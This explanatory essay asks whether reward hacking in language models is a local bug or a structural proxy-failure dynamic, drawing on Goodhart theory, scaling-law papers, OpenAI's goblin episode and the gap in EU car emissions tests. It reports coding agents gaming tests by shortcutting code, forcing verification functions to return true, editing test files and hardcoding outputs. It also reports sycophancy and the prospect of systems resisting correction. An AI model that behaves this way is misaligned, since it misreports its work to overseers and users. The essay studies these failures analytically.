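# How to tell a local bug from a structural proxy failure in language models

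## What a proxy failure is and why it can be read in two ways

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text and then go through further training for particular jobs, such as programming. To train a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands), engineers give it a problem, let it work, and run automatic tests on the result. When the tests pass, the training process adjusts the model to make whatever it just did more likely. Training that reinforces high-scoring behaviour in this way is called reinforcement learning.

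A program can pass the tests without solving the problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces working notes that OpenAI models generated during training. In one, the model's code keeps timing out. The model then writes that the tests only call the program's main function and check what it returns, so for an empty input the program could skip the work and report success immediately. The plan ends with "Let's hack." In another, the model proposes making a verification function always return true. If tricks like these get past the tests, they receive the same score as a program that works.

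Passing the tests is a proxy here, a measure people use in place of what they actually want, which is working code. A proxy failure happens when optimising the proxy raises the measure but doesn't improve what people want, or makes it worse. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The problem is older than computers. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. Neth claims that maximising such a measure does harm under certain conditions, not that it always does.

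Conversation has no test suite, so companies use a different proxy. They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how this training can amplify surface features that tended to win approval, such as length or an authoritative tone, which are easier for the model to produce than better reasoning. Agreement with the user is another such feature, and amplifying it leads to sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

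Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", underlies both cases. Wang and colleagues explain the mechanism. Let r* be the true worth of an answer, which nobody can observe directly, and r̃ the score that training uses. Early in training, both rise together because higher-scoring answers are usually better. With more optimisation, the model drifts towards kinds of answer that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the gap r* − r̃ can become large. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as training that systematically shifts the model towards answers with the highest r̃ while r* gets worse. The scorer also treats some different answers alike, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) also includes the milder case in which further optimisation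 of the metric merely stops helping.

Few people would dispute these facts about the coding agent, but they disagree about what kind of failure its cheating was. One reading is that it was a local bug, a failure with a specific cause in one system or training run, which a targeted fix removes for good. In this case the cause would be a weak test, and the fix would be to write a better one. The other reading is that the cheating came from a structural proxy-failure dynamic, a process in which optimisation, limited checking and incentives keep producing new proxy failures after people have fixed the old ones.

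### Where the structural reading comes from

The structural reading draws heavily on *What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Part I, "You get what you measure", develops its argument in stages.

Christiano contrasts two kinds of task. Someone who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't work this way, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction with helping someone live a good life. Institutions already find the first task in each pair easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the difference because it can search through an enormous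 number of strategies as long as it has a score to guide the search.

People will build proxies for what they care about and optimise for them, but over time the proxies will stop matching the goals. In Christiano's example, a police force that optimises for fewer complaints and a greater reported sense of security ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

The obvious response is to fix the proxy, and Christiano grants that this works for a while, as people recognise the problem, improve the measure and add ad hoc restrictions. But he argues that as the whole system grows more complex, repairing it becomes too hard for people to reason through directly, and the repairs come to depend on trial and error too. Trial and error needs a score, so the repairs have a proxy of their own, which can fail in the same way as the first. In the coding agent example, suppose a company builds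 a detector for test-gaming and judges its fixes by how many detections remain. The count drops whether agents stop gaming the tests or start gaming them in ways the detector misses.

At the end of the story human reasoning can no longer compete, and people gradually lose the ability to steer. There may be no single moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a time, and well-informed observers disagree in good faith about whether the situation is good or bad. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". (Part II of the post concerns systems that seek influence, a separate worry which the proxy argument does not need.)

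All of this is a forecast without data, and the claim about repairs does not follow from Goodhart's law alone. If people can keep judging repairs directly, by checking whether the code works, the loss of steering does not follow either. Christiano expects fixes to succeed at first, so a run of successful fixes now would fit his account as well as it fits the local-bug reading. Even a persistent failure in coding agents would be much narrower than a failure of society as a whole.

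The post also gives little explanation of why people who see the problem would not simply stop. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, proposes five reasons. First, any actor who holds back alone loses ground to those who don't. Second, people who profit from the bad proxy lobby against limits on it. Third, the situation looks ambiguous because the easily defined metrics are probably all going up. Fourth, society comes to depend on the systems. Fifth, the systems themselves may eventually oppose correction. One of Clarke's examples is a police chief who realises that crime-prediction software is biased, but whose career would suffer if reported crime rose without it. Rohin Shah objected to this example in a comment, arguing that people might, on reflection, prefer lower crime with a biased algorithm to higher crime with only human bias. The first four reasons don't depend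 on anything unusual about the AI and could apply to any profitable measure that has become a bad proxy.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) shifts attention from the individual system to competition between firms. It describes a "production web" of companies that automate their management because those that don't fall behind. These companies trade more and more with one another and pursue something like maximum production, whether or not people benefit. Critch retells the story with engineering automated before management, and again with banks that adapt to the new companies, with the same ending each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps heading there even if one member wanders off. He adds to Christiano's account the claim that correcting one model or company may achieve little,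 because the same competitive pressure acts on all the others. Critch supports this claim with stories rather than measurements, and he regards work on individual systems and work on the competitive pressure as complementary.

### Dantzig's diet and the opposing reading

In 2019, the year of Christiano's post, the pseudonymous author grue_slinky gave an early statement of the other side in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, raising three objections but calling none of them decisive. Machine learning was already widely used by the end of the 2010s, yet there was no particular sign of the process Christiano described. It was also unclear why ease of measurement should be the limitation to worry about. One could tell an alarming story about machine learning's need for huge datasets or its weakness at learning causes.

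Finally, grue_slinky objected on historical grounds that people usually apply a new method as widely as they can, quickly notice where it doesn't solve the actual problem, and stop using it there. George Dantzig invented the simplex method, a procedure for finding the best value of some quantity subject to constraints, and tried it on his own meals. The computer prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list, it prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

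Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, tells the story at greater length, and the details make its lesson less simple. In the early 1950s his doctor advised him to lose weight. He capped his intake at 1,500 calories a day and set out to maximise the feeling of being full. No table lists that feeling, so he measured it as the weight of each food minus the weight of its water, and fed data on more than 500 foods into an IBM 701. Vinegar came out on top because his data source gave its water content as zero. He decided that vinegar wasn't a food. The next day the program suggested bouillon cubes. He tried four in a cup of hot water, spat out the brine, and set a limit of three. The program then suggested two pounds of bran a day, and when he limited the bran, it substituted two pounds of blackstrap molasses. His wife Anne, who had been doing the cooking, then took the good ideas from the menus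 and put him on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

The critique is right about the main thing. Everyone could see that the menus were absurd, and the bad proxy lasted only days. But each of Dantzig's own fixes was a patch, meaning a fix that closes one exploit or suppresses one behaviour and leaves the proxy in place, and after each patch a new absurdity turned up. The series ended when Anne put her own judgement in place of the formula. That was a proxy change: a fix that replaces or substantially improves the measure itself. So the anecdote contains the structural pattern in miniature along with the way out of it. (Three patches are not many, and with enough upper limits Dantzig might have reached an edible diet anyway.)

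It also matters that Dantzig planned to follow the diet himself. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought this was crazy, since they solved models to produce plans "for others to follow, not for ourselves". But it meant that Dantzig would have suffered from a bad proxy himself. He could also recognise a bad menu at a glance, and nobody was making money from the vinegar. His program only gave advice, as a commenter noted in reply to the critique, whereas Christiano had in mind systems that act and can do damage before anyone notices. Much of the argument about language models is about whether these conditions hold for them too.

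Christiano is closer to his critic than the two posts suggest. In the discussion under his post, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even in futures where they fail, he expected them typically to "avoid the most overt failures", such as systems that corrupt their own sensors or kill people. He reasoned that most routes to such behaviour pass through intermediate stages with hints of corruption, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He thought this protection would break down eventually, but late. For the remaining failures, he imagined people training systems to bring about videos they rate as acceptable, and the videos still looking fine after things have gone wrong. In the same thread, Carl Shulman doubted that such an intermediate state would be stable, since people with fairly well-aligned AI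 would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo earlier damage.

This makes the structural reading hard to test. Both sides expect people to catch and correct failures as plain as the vinegar. If the failures that count are the ones nobody sees, then a lack of observed failures proves little, and anyone who holds the structural view should explain what would count against it. Donald Hobson, another commenter, described a system that optimises for low crime figures and finds that a longer crime-report form lowers them. People notice and patch this, and the system would need many more rounds to find a method they missed. Hobson offered this as a reason to expect slow and fairly minor trouble, but it also describes how repeated patching can filter out every failure except the hidden ones.

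### Why the answer matters

The dispute continues. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues write that reward hacking is "not just a simple bug". They argue that it arises because complicated human aims are compressed into a simple score, the model is strongly optimised against that score, and the model and scorer adapt to each other, which can stabilise blind spots instead of removing them. They call the outcome inevitable, which is a strong claim to base on what they themselves call a hypothesis.

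The nearest thing to a 2026 statement of the other side is OpenAI's April explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT had become fixated on goblins and gremlins. As Rogero summarises it, the company had built a scoring model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and that model happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. The models in training picked up the habit, and OpenAI reinforced it by fine-tuning new models on their outputs. This failure had a specific cause and an obvious place to intervene. But it is only one failure, and Rogero presents it as an example of the general problem, for which, in his view, the field does not yet have a solution that holds up as models become more capable. The trend is also in dispute. By Rogero's account, a test called SpecBench showed less reward hacking in more capable models, while a report from the coding company Cursor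 generally showed more, except in GPT models.

The two readings call for different work from the engineers in charge of the coding agent. If the cheating is a local bug, they should patch it by rewriting the weak test and locking the files that the agent tampered with. If it comes from a structural dynamic, the patch will only help for a while. A lasting remedy may require a different measure, such as the judgement of the people who have to use the code; a different incentive, if the company sells its model on the strength of test scores; or a different institution, if nobody outside the company does any checking. Between the two is a shared-method defect, which appears in many systems because companies train them in the same way and would end if the method changed.

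Treating a bug as structural means rebuilding a whole system of measurement when one better test would have been enough. The opposite mistake, patching a structural failure as if it were a bug, is harder to notice because every patch appears to work.

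## State what each reading predicts before looking at the evidence

Both readings predict that the cheating stops on the day engineers close an exploit, but they differ on what happens in the following months. Comparing them fairly requires writing down what each predicts before looking at any results, because either is easy to fit to events once they are known. The comparison also needs a third hypothesis, a defect in a shared method, because such a defect can look a lot like a structural dynamic.

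### Three hypotheses and what each forbids

Wang and colleagues say that training on human comparisons can amplify habits such as excessive length. Suppose chatbots from five companies all pad their answers.

If the padding is a local bug, each company made its own mistake, such as telling its raters to reward thoroughness, and each can correct that mistake permanently. If it is a shared-method defect, all five companies train a scoring model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and scoring models trained that way overrate length. A company that patches the padding will see it return with the next round of training, because the scorer still overrates length. Switching to a scorer without this fault ends the padding at all five companies. If the padding comes from a structural dynamic, the switch also ends it, but the new scorer is still a stand-in for quality. Because the companies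 optimise hard for it and can check only some of the results, the chatbots soon start doing something else that scores well but doesn't help anyone.

If the cause is a defect in a method that companies share, we should expect the failure both to recur and to appear at several companies. Seeing the same failure return three times at four companies is therefore good evidence against a local bug, but hardly any evidence for a structural dynamic. To tell a shared-method defect from a structural dynamic, we need to see what happens when companies change the method but keep optimising as hard as before.

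Each hypothesis applies to a family of failures, not a whole model. For example, ChatGPT's fixation on goblins could be a local bug even if test-gaming in the same company's coding agents is not.

Four observations help tell the hypotheses apart: whether the failure returns after a fix, whether anyone gains from keeping the proxy, whether the detection rate (the share of failures that observers notice) is falling, and whether the failure appears across firms.

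| | Local bug | Shared-method defect | Structural dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return after a fix | No return once the cause is gone | Returns after patches, ends after a change of method | Returns in new forms after patches, and in time after changes of method |
| Gain from keeping the proxy | None needed; the company wants the bug gone | None needed; companies keep the method from habit or for lack of a better one | Someone with a say over the measure profits from it, so replacement is slow or partial |
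| Falling detectability | No lasting fall | Possible while the method is in use, reversed when it changes | Detection rate falls as patches remove the visible failures and leave the rest |
| Spread across firms | One system, or systems derived from it | Firms that use the method, and no others | Firms with different methods but similar pressures |
| What the hypothesis forbids | A return after engineers have removed the named cause; independent appearance at many firms | An undiminished failure after firms abandon the method; equal rates at firms that never used it | Patches that hold for years under stronger optimisation, while checks that don't rely on the proxy find nothing |

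The row on gain is the weakest of these because companies profit from most of the measures they keep, including good ones. A proxy's profitability explains why a failure might last, but it doesn't show that there is one.

"Forbids" is also a little too strong. Engineers sometimes misidentify a cause, so a real local bug may return once, and a particular patch may hold for years even under a structural dynamic. The predictions are therefore probabilities, and we can compare them with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If a failure has an 80% chance of returning after a patch under the structural dynamic and a 20% chance under a local bug, a return has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the structural dynamic.

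These percentages are invented, but they illustrate two things. If the chance of a return under a shared-method defect is 70%, the same return favours the structural dynamic over that defect by only 80 to 70, which is next to nothing. And if a return counts for the structural dynamic, a lasting fix has to count against it. Here the chance of no return is 20% under the structural dynamic and 80% under a local bug, so a fix that holds has a ratio of 4 in the other direction. (Combining the ratios from several observations takes more care, since the observations may not be independent.)

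### Two ways to escape refutation

A defender of the local-bug reading can call every new failure a new bug by describing each one narrowly enough. Suppose a coding agent edits the test file, and the engineers lock the file. The agent then writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Whether this is the old failure or a new one depends on how narrowly the old one was described.

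Before applying a fix, engineers should write down which proxy failed and what range of behaviour the fix should end. Any later behaviour within that range that raises the same measure without doing the task counts as a return of the failure, even if the trick is different. The engineers may make a narrow claim, for instance that locking the test file will stop the agent editing tests. If the fix works, it shows only that file-editing was a local bug, and they can't cite it as evidence about test-gaming in general.

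A defender of the structural reading can say that every successful fix only hid the failure better. Christiano's account makes this easy, because he expects people to catch the overt failures and miss the rest. To prevent this, the rule is to name in advance a check that isn't used in training and should expose hidden failures, such as a second set of tests or an expert reading a random sample, and to accept what it finds. Anyone who still claims that failures are hidden has to produce one or show a measured fall in the detection rate.

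*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case in which a separate measure served this purpose. An edit to a system's prompt raised the system's pass rate with an automated judge of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge rewarded. The system's task was to identify defects, and its precision (the share of reported defects that are real) didn't change. Wahi also asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures, since that evaluation is also imperfect.

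This second rule will sometimes clear a system whose failures were also hidden from the independent check. But a hypothesis that no check could count against predicts finding failures and finding none equally well, so neither result supports it.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Wang and colleagues call their account of compressed aims, strong optimisation and mutual adaptation the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. They expect exploitation to escalate as models improve. It would start with surface features such as length, then move to reasoning that only looks sound, then to the judge's biases, and finally to tampering with tests and logs.

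Compression alone doesn't cause a failure, as Wahi points out. A score that is always five points too high is wrong about every answer but still ranks them all correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm. A failure requires a score that ranks some answers in the wrong order.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined this idea formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. A proxy and the true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′). Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

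Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). Rounding the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (true value 3).

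The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers much larger sets. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that, starting from some policy, one can nudge the action probabilities a little in any direction without leaving the set. Under these conditions an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value. (A true reward that is the same for every policy is the other trivial exception.)

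A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Two such sums with different weights increase in different directions, so some small change to the policy always raises one and lowers the other. Looking only at policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't rule out such a change, because those policies also contain an open set.

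For a finite set of policies, the opposite is true, and there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a perfect copy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from the original statement. The policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line.

People sometimes conclude more about chatbots from this theorem than it supports. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent don't strictly contain an open set, and the theorem is a guide rather than a proof about any particular model. The definition also counts misrankings that make almost no difference and policies that training would never reach, such as Skalse and colleagues' example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They write that hackability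 is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs only if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Repair can succeed under this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy corrected by its method is not hackable in this sense.

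### Why quality can rise first and fall later

The theorem shows that a bad step exists somewhere, but it doesn't explain why training would take good steps first and bad ones later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) offers a geometric explanation. It describes each policy by its visit counts. The achievable combinations of counts form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest.

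Suppose we want a walker to get as far east as possible, but we score progress north-east. Walking north-east also takes the walker east, until a fence running north-north-west blocks the way. Following the fence still raises the score, though more slowly, but it takes the walker back west. The fences represent the faces of the solid. Each time training hits a face, it changes direction, and true reward may start to fall. The risk is smaller when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small, and it grows with the amount of optimisation.

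Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly connected states, with randomly drawn rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so the effect was common but absent from most runs. We can't apply that rate to language models, because it comes from random rewards in toy environments.

They also derive a stopping rule as a remedy. If θ is the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward, training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the proxy's own magnitude. Beyond that point, at least one true reward compatible with θ would begin to fall. In their experiments, this rule prevented every decline, but it often stopped training while true reward was still rising, which lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

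The rule requires a value for θ and fails if that value is too low. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from a more expensive but more reliable evaluation, such as expert judgement. That is reasonable for code that an expert can review in an hour. It helps much less with hard-to-check tasks, whose results neither a program nor an expert can verify quickly, and those tasks are the most important for the structural reading.

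### The curve of Gao and colleagues

Geometry gives the shape of the decline but not its scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a curve for language models. Because asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" scoring model to define true quality. They trained smaller scoring models on its choices and optimised GPT-3-series models against these proxies.

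They measure optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model, averaged over the trained model's answers. If training has changed nothing, the divergence is zero. Generating ten answers and keeping the one with the highest score gives a divergence of about 1.4, and keeping the best of a thousand gives about 5.9.

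With d as the square root of this divergence, the formula that fitted gold quality under reinforcement learning was

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where R(0) = 0 is the quality of the starting model. The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy goes wrong. Take α = 1 and β = 0.5. The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d, which is zero when ln d = 1, so true quality peaks at d ≈ 2.7 with a gain of about 1.36. By d = 5 the gain has slipped back to roughly 1. It reaches zero when ln d = 2, at d ≈ 7.4, and at d = 10 the model is worse than it was before training (R ≈ −1.5). The proxy score tends to keep rising the whole way.

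The size of the problem depends heavily on the constants. If β is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the peak moves from d ≈ 2.7 to d ≈ 20. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as they used larger scoring models, while α hardly changed, so better proxies did postpone the decline. The larger of the two language models they optimised gained less from training but didn't exploit the proxy more, which is awkward for anyone who thinks capability alone makes hacking worse. (Two sizes are not many.)

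The experiment is now out of date as a measurement of actual systems. It also treated the gold model as correct by definition, so it left out every case in which human raters choose an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that the curve might not hold for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supported the general pattern for methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate scoring model. With GPT-4's verdicts used as a proxy for true quality, the formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

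An imperfect proxy doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. Wahi cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on where the proxy's errors lie.

The failure rate also varies with the training. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, trained models about the size of GPT-2 and compared their answers to the same prompts at successive stages. Under the most aggressive setting, 37 of 256 comparisons showed reward hacking, meaning that the learned score rose while an outside judge's rating fell. In another 27 of the 256, both scores fell, which is bad training but not a proxy failure, since the learned score reflected the damage. With a moderate penalty for drifting from the starting model, only 1 of 128 comparisons showed reward hacking. Penalising answers the scorer was uncertain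 about lowered the aggressive setting's hacking rate from 14.45% to about 11%, but the confidence interval for that reduction includes zero.

### What happens when the proxy changes too

All of these results except the repair proof concern a fixed proxy. Companies update their proxies, and the readings differ on whether the updates keep up. Wahi makes the same distinction between a model that adapts to a fixed scorer and a model and scorer that adapt to each other.

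Gao and colleagues calculated what their formula implies if developers use k scorers in turn, each for an equal share of the distance d. The gain is βd ln k higher than with a single fixed scorer. In the example above, training as far as d ≈ 7.4 against one fixed scorer eliminates the whole benefit. With four scorers in turn, the same distance yields a gain of about 5.1, and the gain peaks later, at d ≈ 10.9. By this calculation, regularly replacing the scorer could delay the decline for as long as the replacements continue.

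But the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which means that the fourth scorer judges the fourth model as well as the first scorer judged the first. That assumption is in dispute, and the formula doesn't determine whether it holds. If answers become harder to check as models improve, β rises and each renewal helps less, but if checking improves along with the models, β stays flat or falls.

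Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment on a small scale. In each of four rounds, they collected fresh preferences on the current model's answers, retrained the scorer and trained the model again. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and training each scorer on the data from all rounds so far, instead of only the latest, helped a great deal. Gains shrank after three rounds for most variants, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every design. Some variants that started each round from the previous round's model never recovered from early over-optimisation.

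This is encouraging for the view that updates can keep pace, and it is the closest test of the question so far. But the language model had only 410 million parameters, and its preference data came from a fixed gold model. Because the gold model's scores defined quality, its preferences were as reliable in the last round as in the first. The experiment therefore shows that fresh data helps when the data is good, but not whether people would keep producing good data about answers they find hard to check.

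Each further improvement in a proxy also takes much more data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves under simplified assumptions that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. The useful K grows only with ln M, so doubling it requires squaring the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the predicted achievable gain by only about 40%.

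The predicted dependence on M closely fit the results of their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, although plain ln M fit about as well in some settings. The experiments tested choosing among sampled answers and reweighting them, but did not involve human preferences or training the model. The theory also assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance. Collecting new comparisons where the current model has gone wrong, as Wolf and colleagues did, may take less work.

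*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) derives its results for an evaluation system that the agent can't affect. The case that would matter most for the structural reading is an agent capable enough to make the evaluation worse by producing work that is harder to assess, and the paper offers only conjectures about that case.

These theorems show that optimising a fixed, imperfect proxy can make things worse, and they partly explain how. They don't show how large the damage is in a given system, or whether people can update a proxy fast enough to keep the model from exploiting it. Someone who thinks a failure is a local bug can accept all of them and say that the engineers should have replaced that particular proxy sooner. The theorems therefore don't favour the structural reading, because they are equally compatible with the other two hypotheses.

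## Try the criteria on failures whose causes are known

The four tests are meant for disputed failures, but it is safer to try them first on failures whose causes are known. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a single reward signal. In Europe, official figures for cars' fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions drifted away from the cars' actual values on the road, and researchers have measured the gap for cars built since 2001. If the tests can't tell these two cases apart, they won't be much use on harder ones.

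### The goblins

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), these increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

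The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To find the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same training task that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

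OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were switched on. Yet as creature mentions rose during training with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI explains the spread as a loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the playful answers happen to contain goblins. The model then produces more of them, and engineers use some of its answers as examples for fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

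The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures dropped. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. Then GPT-5.5 came out, without a Nerdy option, and mentions went up again.

The goblin failure appeared in GPT-5.1, grew in GPT-5.4 and came back in GPT-5.5 after a fix. A return after a fix would normally count against a local bug, but this one is hardly evidence either way, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause and fixed the process. The invented likelihood ratio of 4 for a return after a fix assumed that engineers had removed the cause. If they haven't, the failure will recur almost every time under any hypothesis, and the ratio drops to about 1.

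There is good evidence for the cause, though it comes from OpenAI itself. Nothing yet shows that the fix is permanent. Figures from a model that OpenAI trained from the start without the faulty reward and the contaminated data would count as evidence, but its April post gives none.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to a patch. It added an instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes, not to mention goblins and similar creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who like the goblins, which would be pointless if the model itself had lost the habit.

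The other three tests cause less trouble here. Nobody was making money from the goblin habit. OpenAI did have a commercial reason to offer personalities, which it added after many users found GPT-5 flat, as Mint's *Explained* recounts, but it was willing to drop this one. The habit developed without affecting any evaluation score, but it became easier to detect once somebody had identified the word, because a text search could then count it. The models with the habit count as one independent case, not three, because they all came from one company, which reused model outputs as training data.

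Rogero treats the goblins as a stage in the history of reward hacking, when simple exploits gave way to more complex feedback loops. This view has some merit. OpenAI removed the reward that started the loop, but it doesn't say in its post that it has stopped fine-tuning models on model-written answers, so another tic could spread the same way. If one does, the goblin fix will still have served its purpose of removing the creatures. The cause of the new tic would be the reuse of outputs, and if other companies had the same trouble for the same reason, the problem would be a shared-method defect.

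### Laboratory and road

In 2009, the European Union (EU) adopted binding limits on the average CO2 emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells. For years, the figure for each model came from a laboratory test on rollers, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. The laboratory figure is the proxy, and the goal is lower emissions on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has been comparing the two since 2012. One of its main sources is Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their mileage and fuel. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From laboratory to road*, used these logs to estimate what the average new EU car emitted on the road in each year. The table gives every second year of their series, in grams of CO2 per kilometre.

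| | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 170 | 166 | 163 | 159 | 146 | 136 | 127 | 120 | 119 |
| Road (estimate) | 182 | 181 | 182 | 180 | 172 | 168 | 166 | 164 | 163 |
| Gap | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% | 18% | 24% | 31% | 37% | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 51 grams and road emissions by 19, so only a little over a third of the official reduction occurred on the road. The limits probably did some good, since road emissions fell by 4 grams between 2001 and 2008 and by 15 between 2008 and 2017. But the gap also widened much faster once the limits were in force. Tietge and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled 15 data sources from eight countries, covering about 1.3 million cars. In their data, the gap grew from 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017.

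Earlier reports in the series concluded that neither driver behaviour nor biofuels could account for the growth, although faster driving could in principle have produced the same curve. The timing also suggests another cause, because a model's gap tended to jump when its manufacturer redesigned it. The laboratory uses "road load" values to imitate air and rolling resistance on the rollers. Manufacturers supplied these values, and independent testers measured higher ones. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that road loads account for more than a third of the gap, and another that tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory account for more than half. Air conditioning, which is off during the test, and other new technology explain smaller shares.

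These were mostly loopholes, whereas the defeat devices at the centre of the 2015 "dieselgate" scandal were illegal. A defeat device is software that recognises a laboratory test and runs the car's pollution controls properly only during the test. According to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, the ICCT helped uncover the scandal. Dieselgate concerned nitrogen oxides, not CO2, so it doesn't explain the figures in the table. But it does show how little a patch can achieve, because regulators could have removed every defeat device in Europe without affecting the road-load loophole.

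The gap stopped growing after 2015, two years before any new test came in. Tietge and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Manufacturers had already met the 2015 target and had some time before the next one. They may have been holding back new models until the new test arrived, or have run out of flexibilities to exploit. Buyers were also turning away from diesel cars, which had larger gaps. Greater scrutiny after the scandal may have helped too. A failure that stops growing when the pressure eases has not necessarily been fixed.

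### Whether the new test closed the gap

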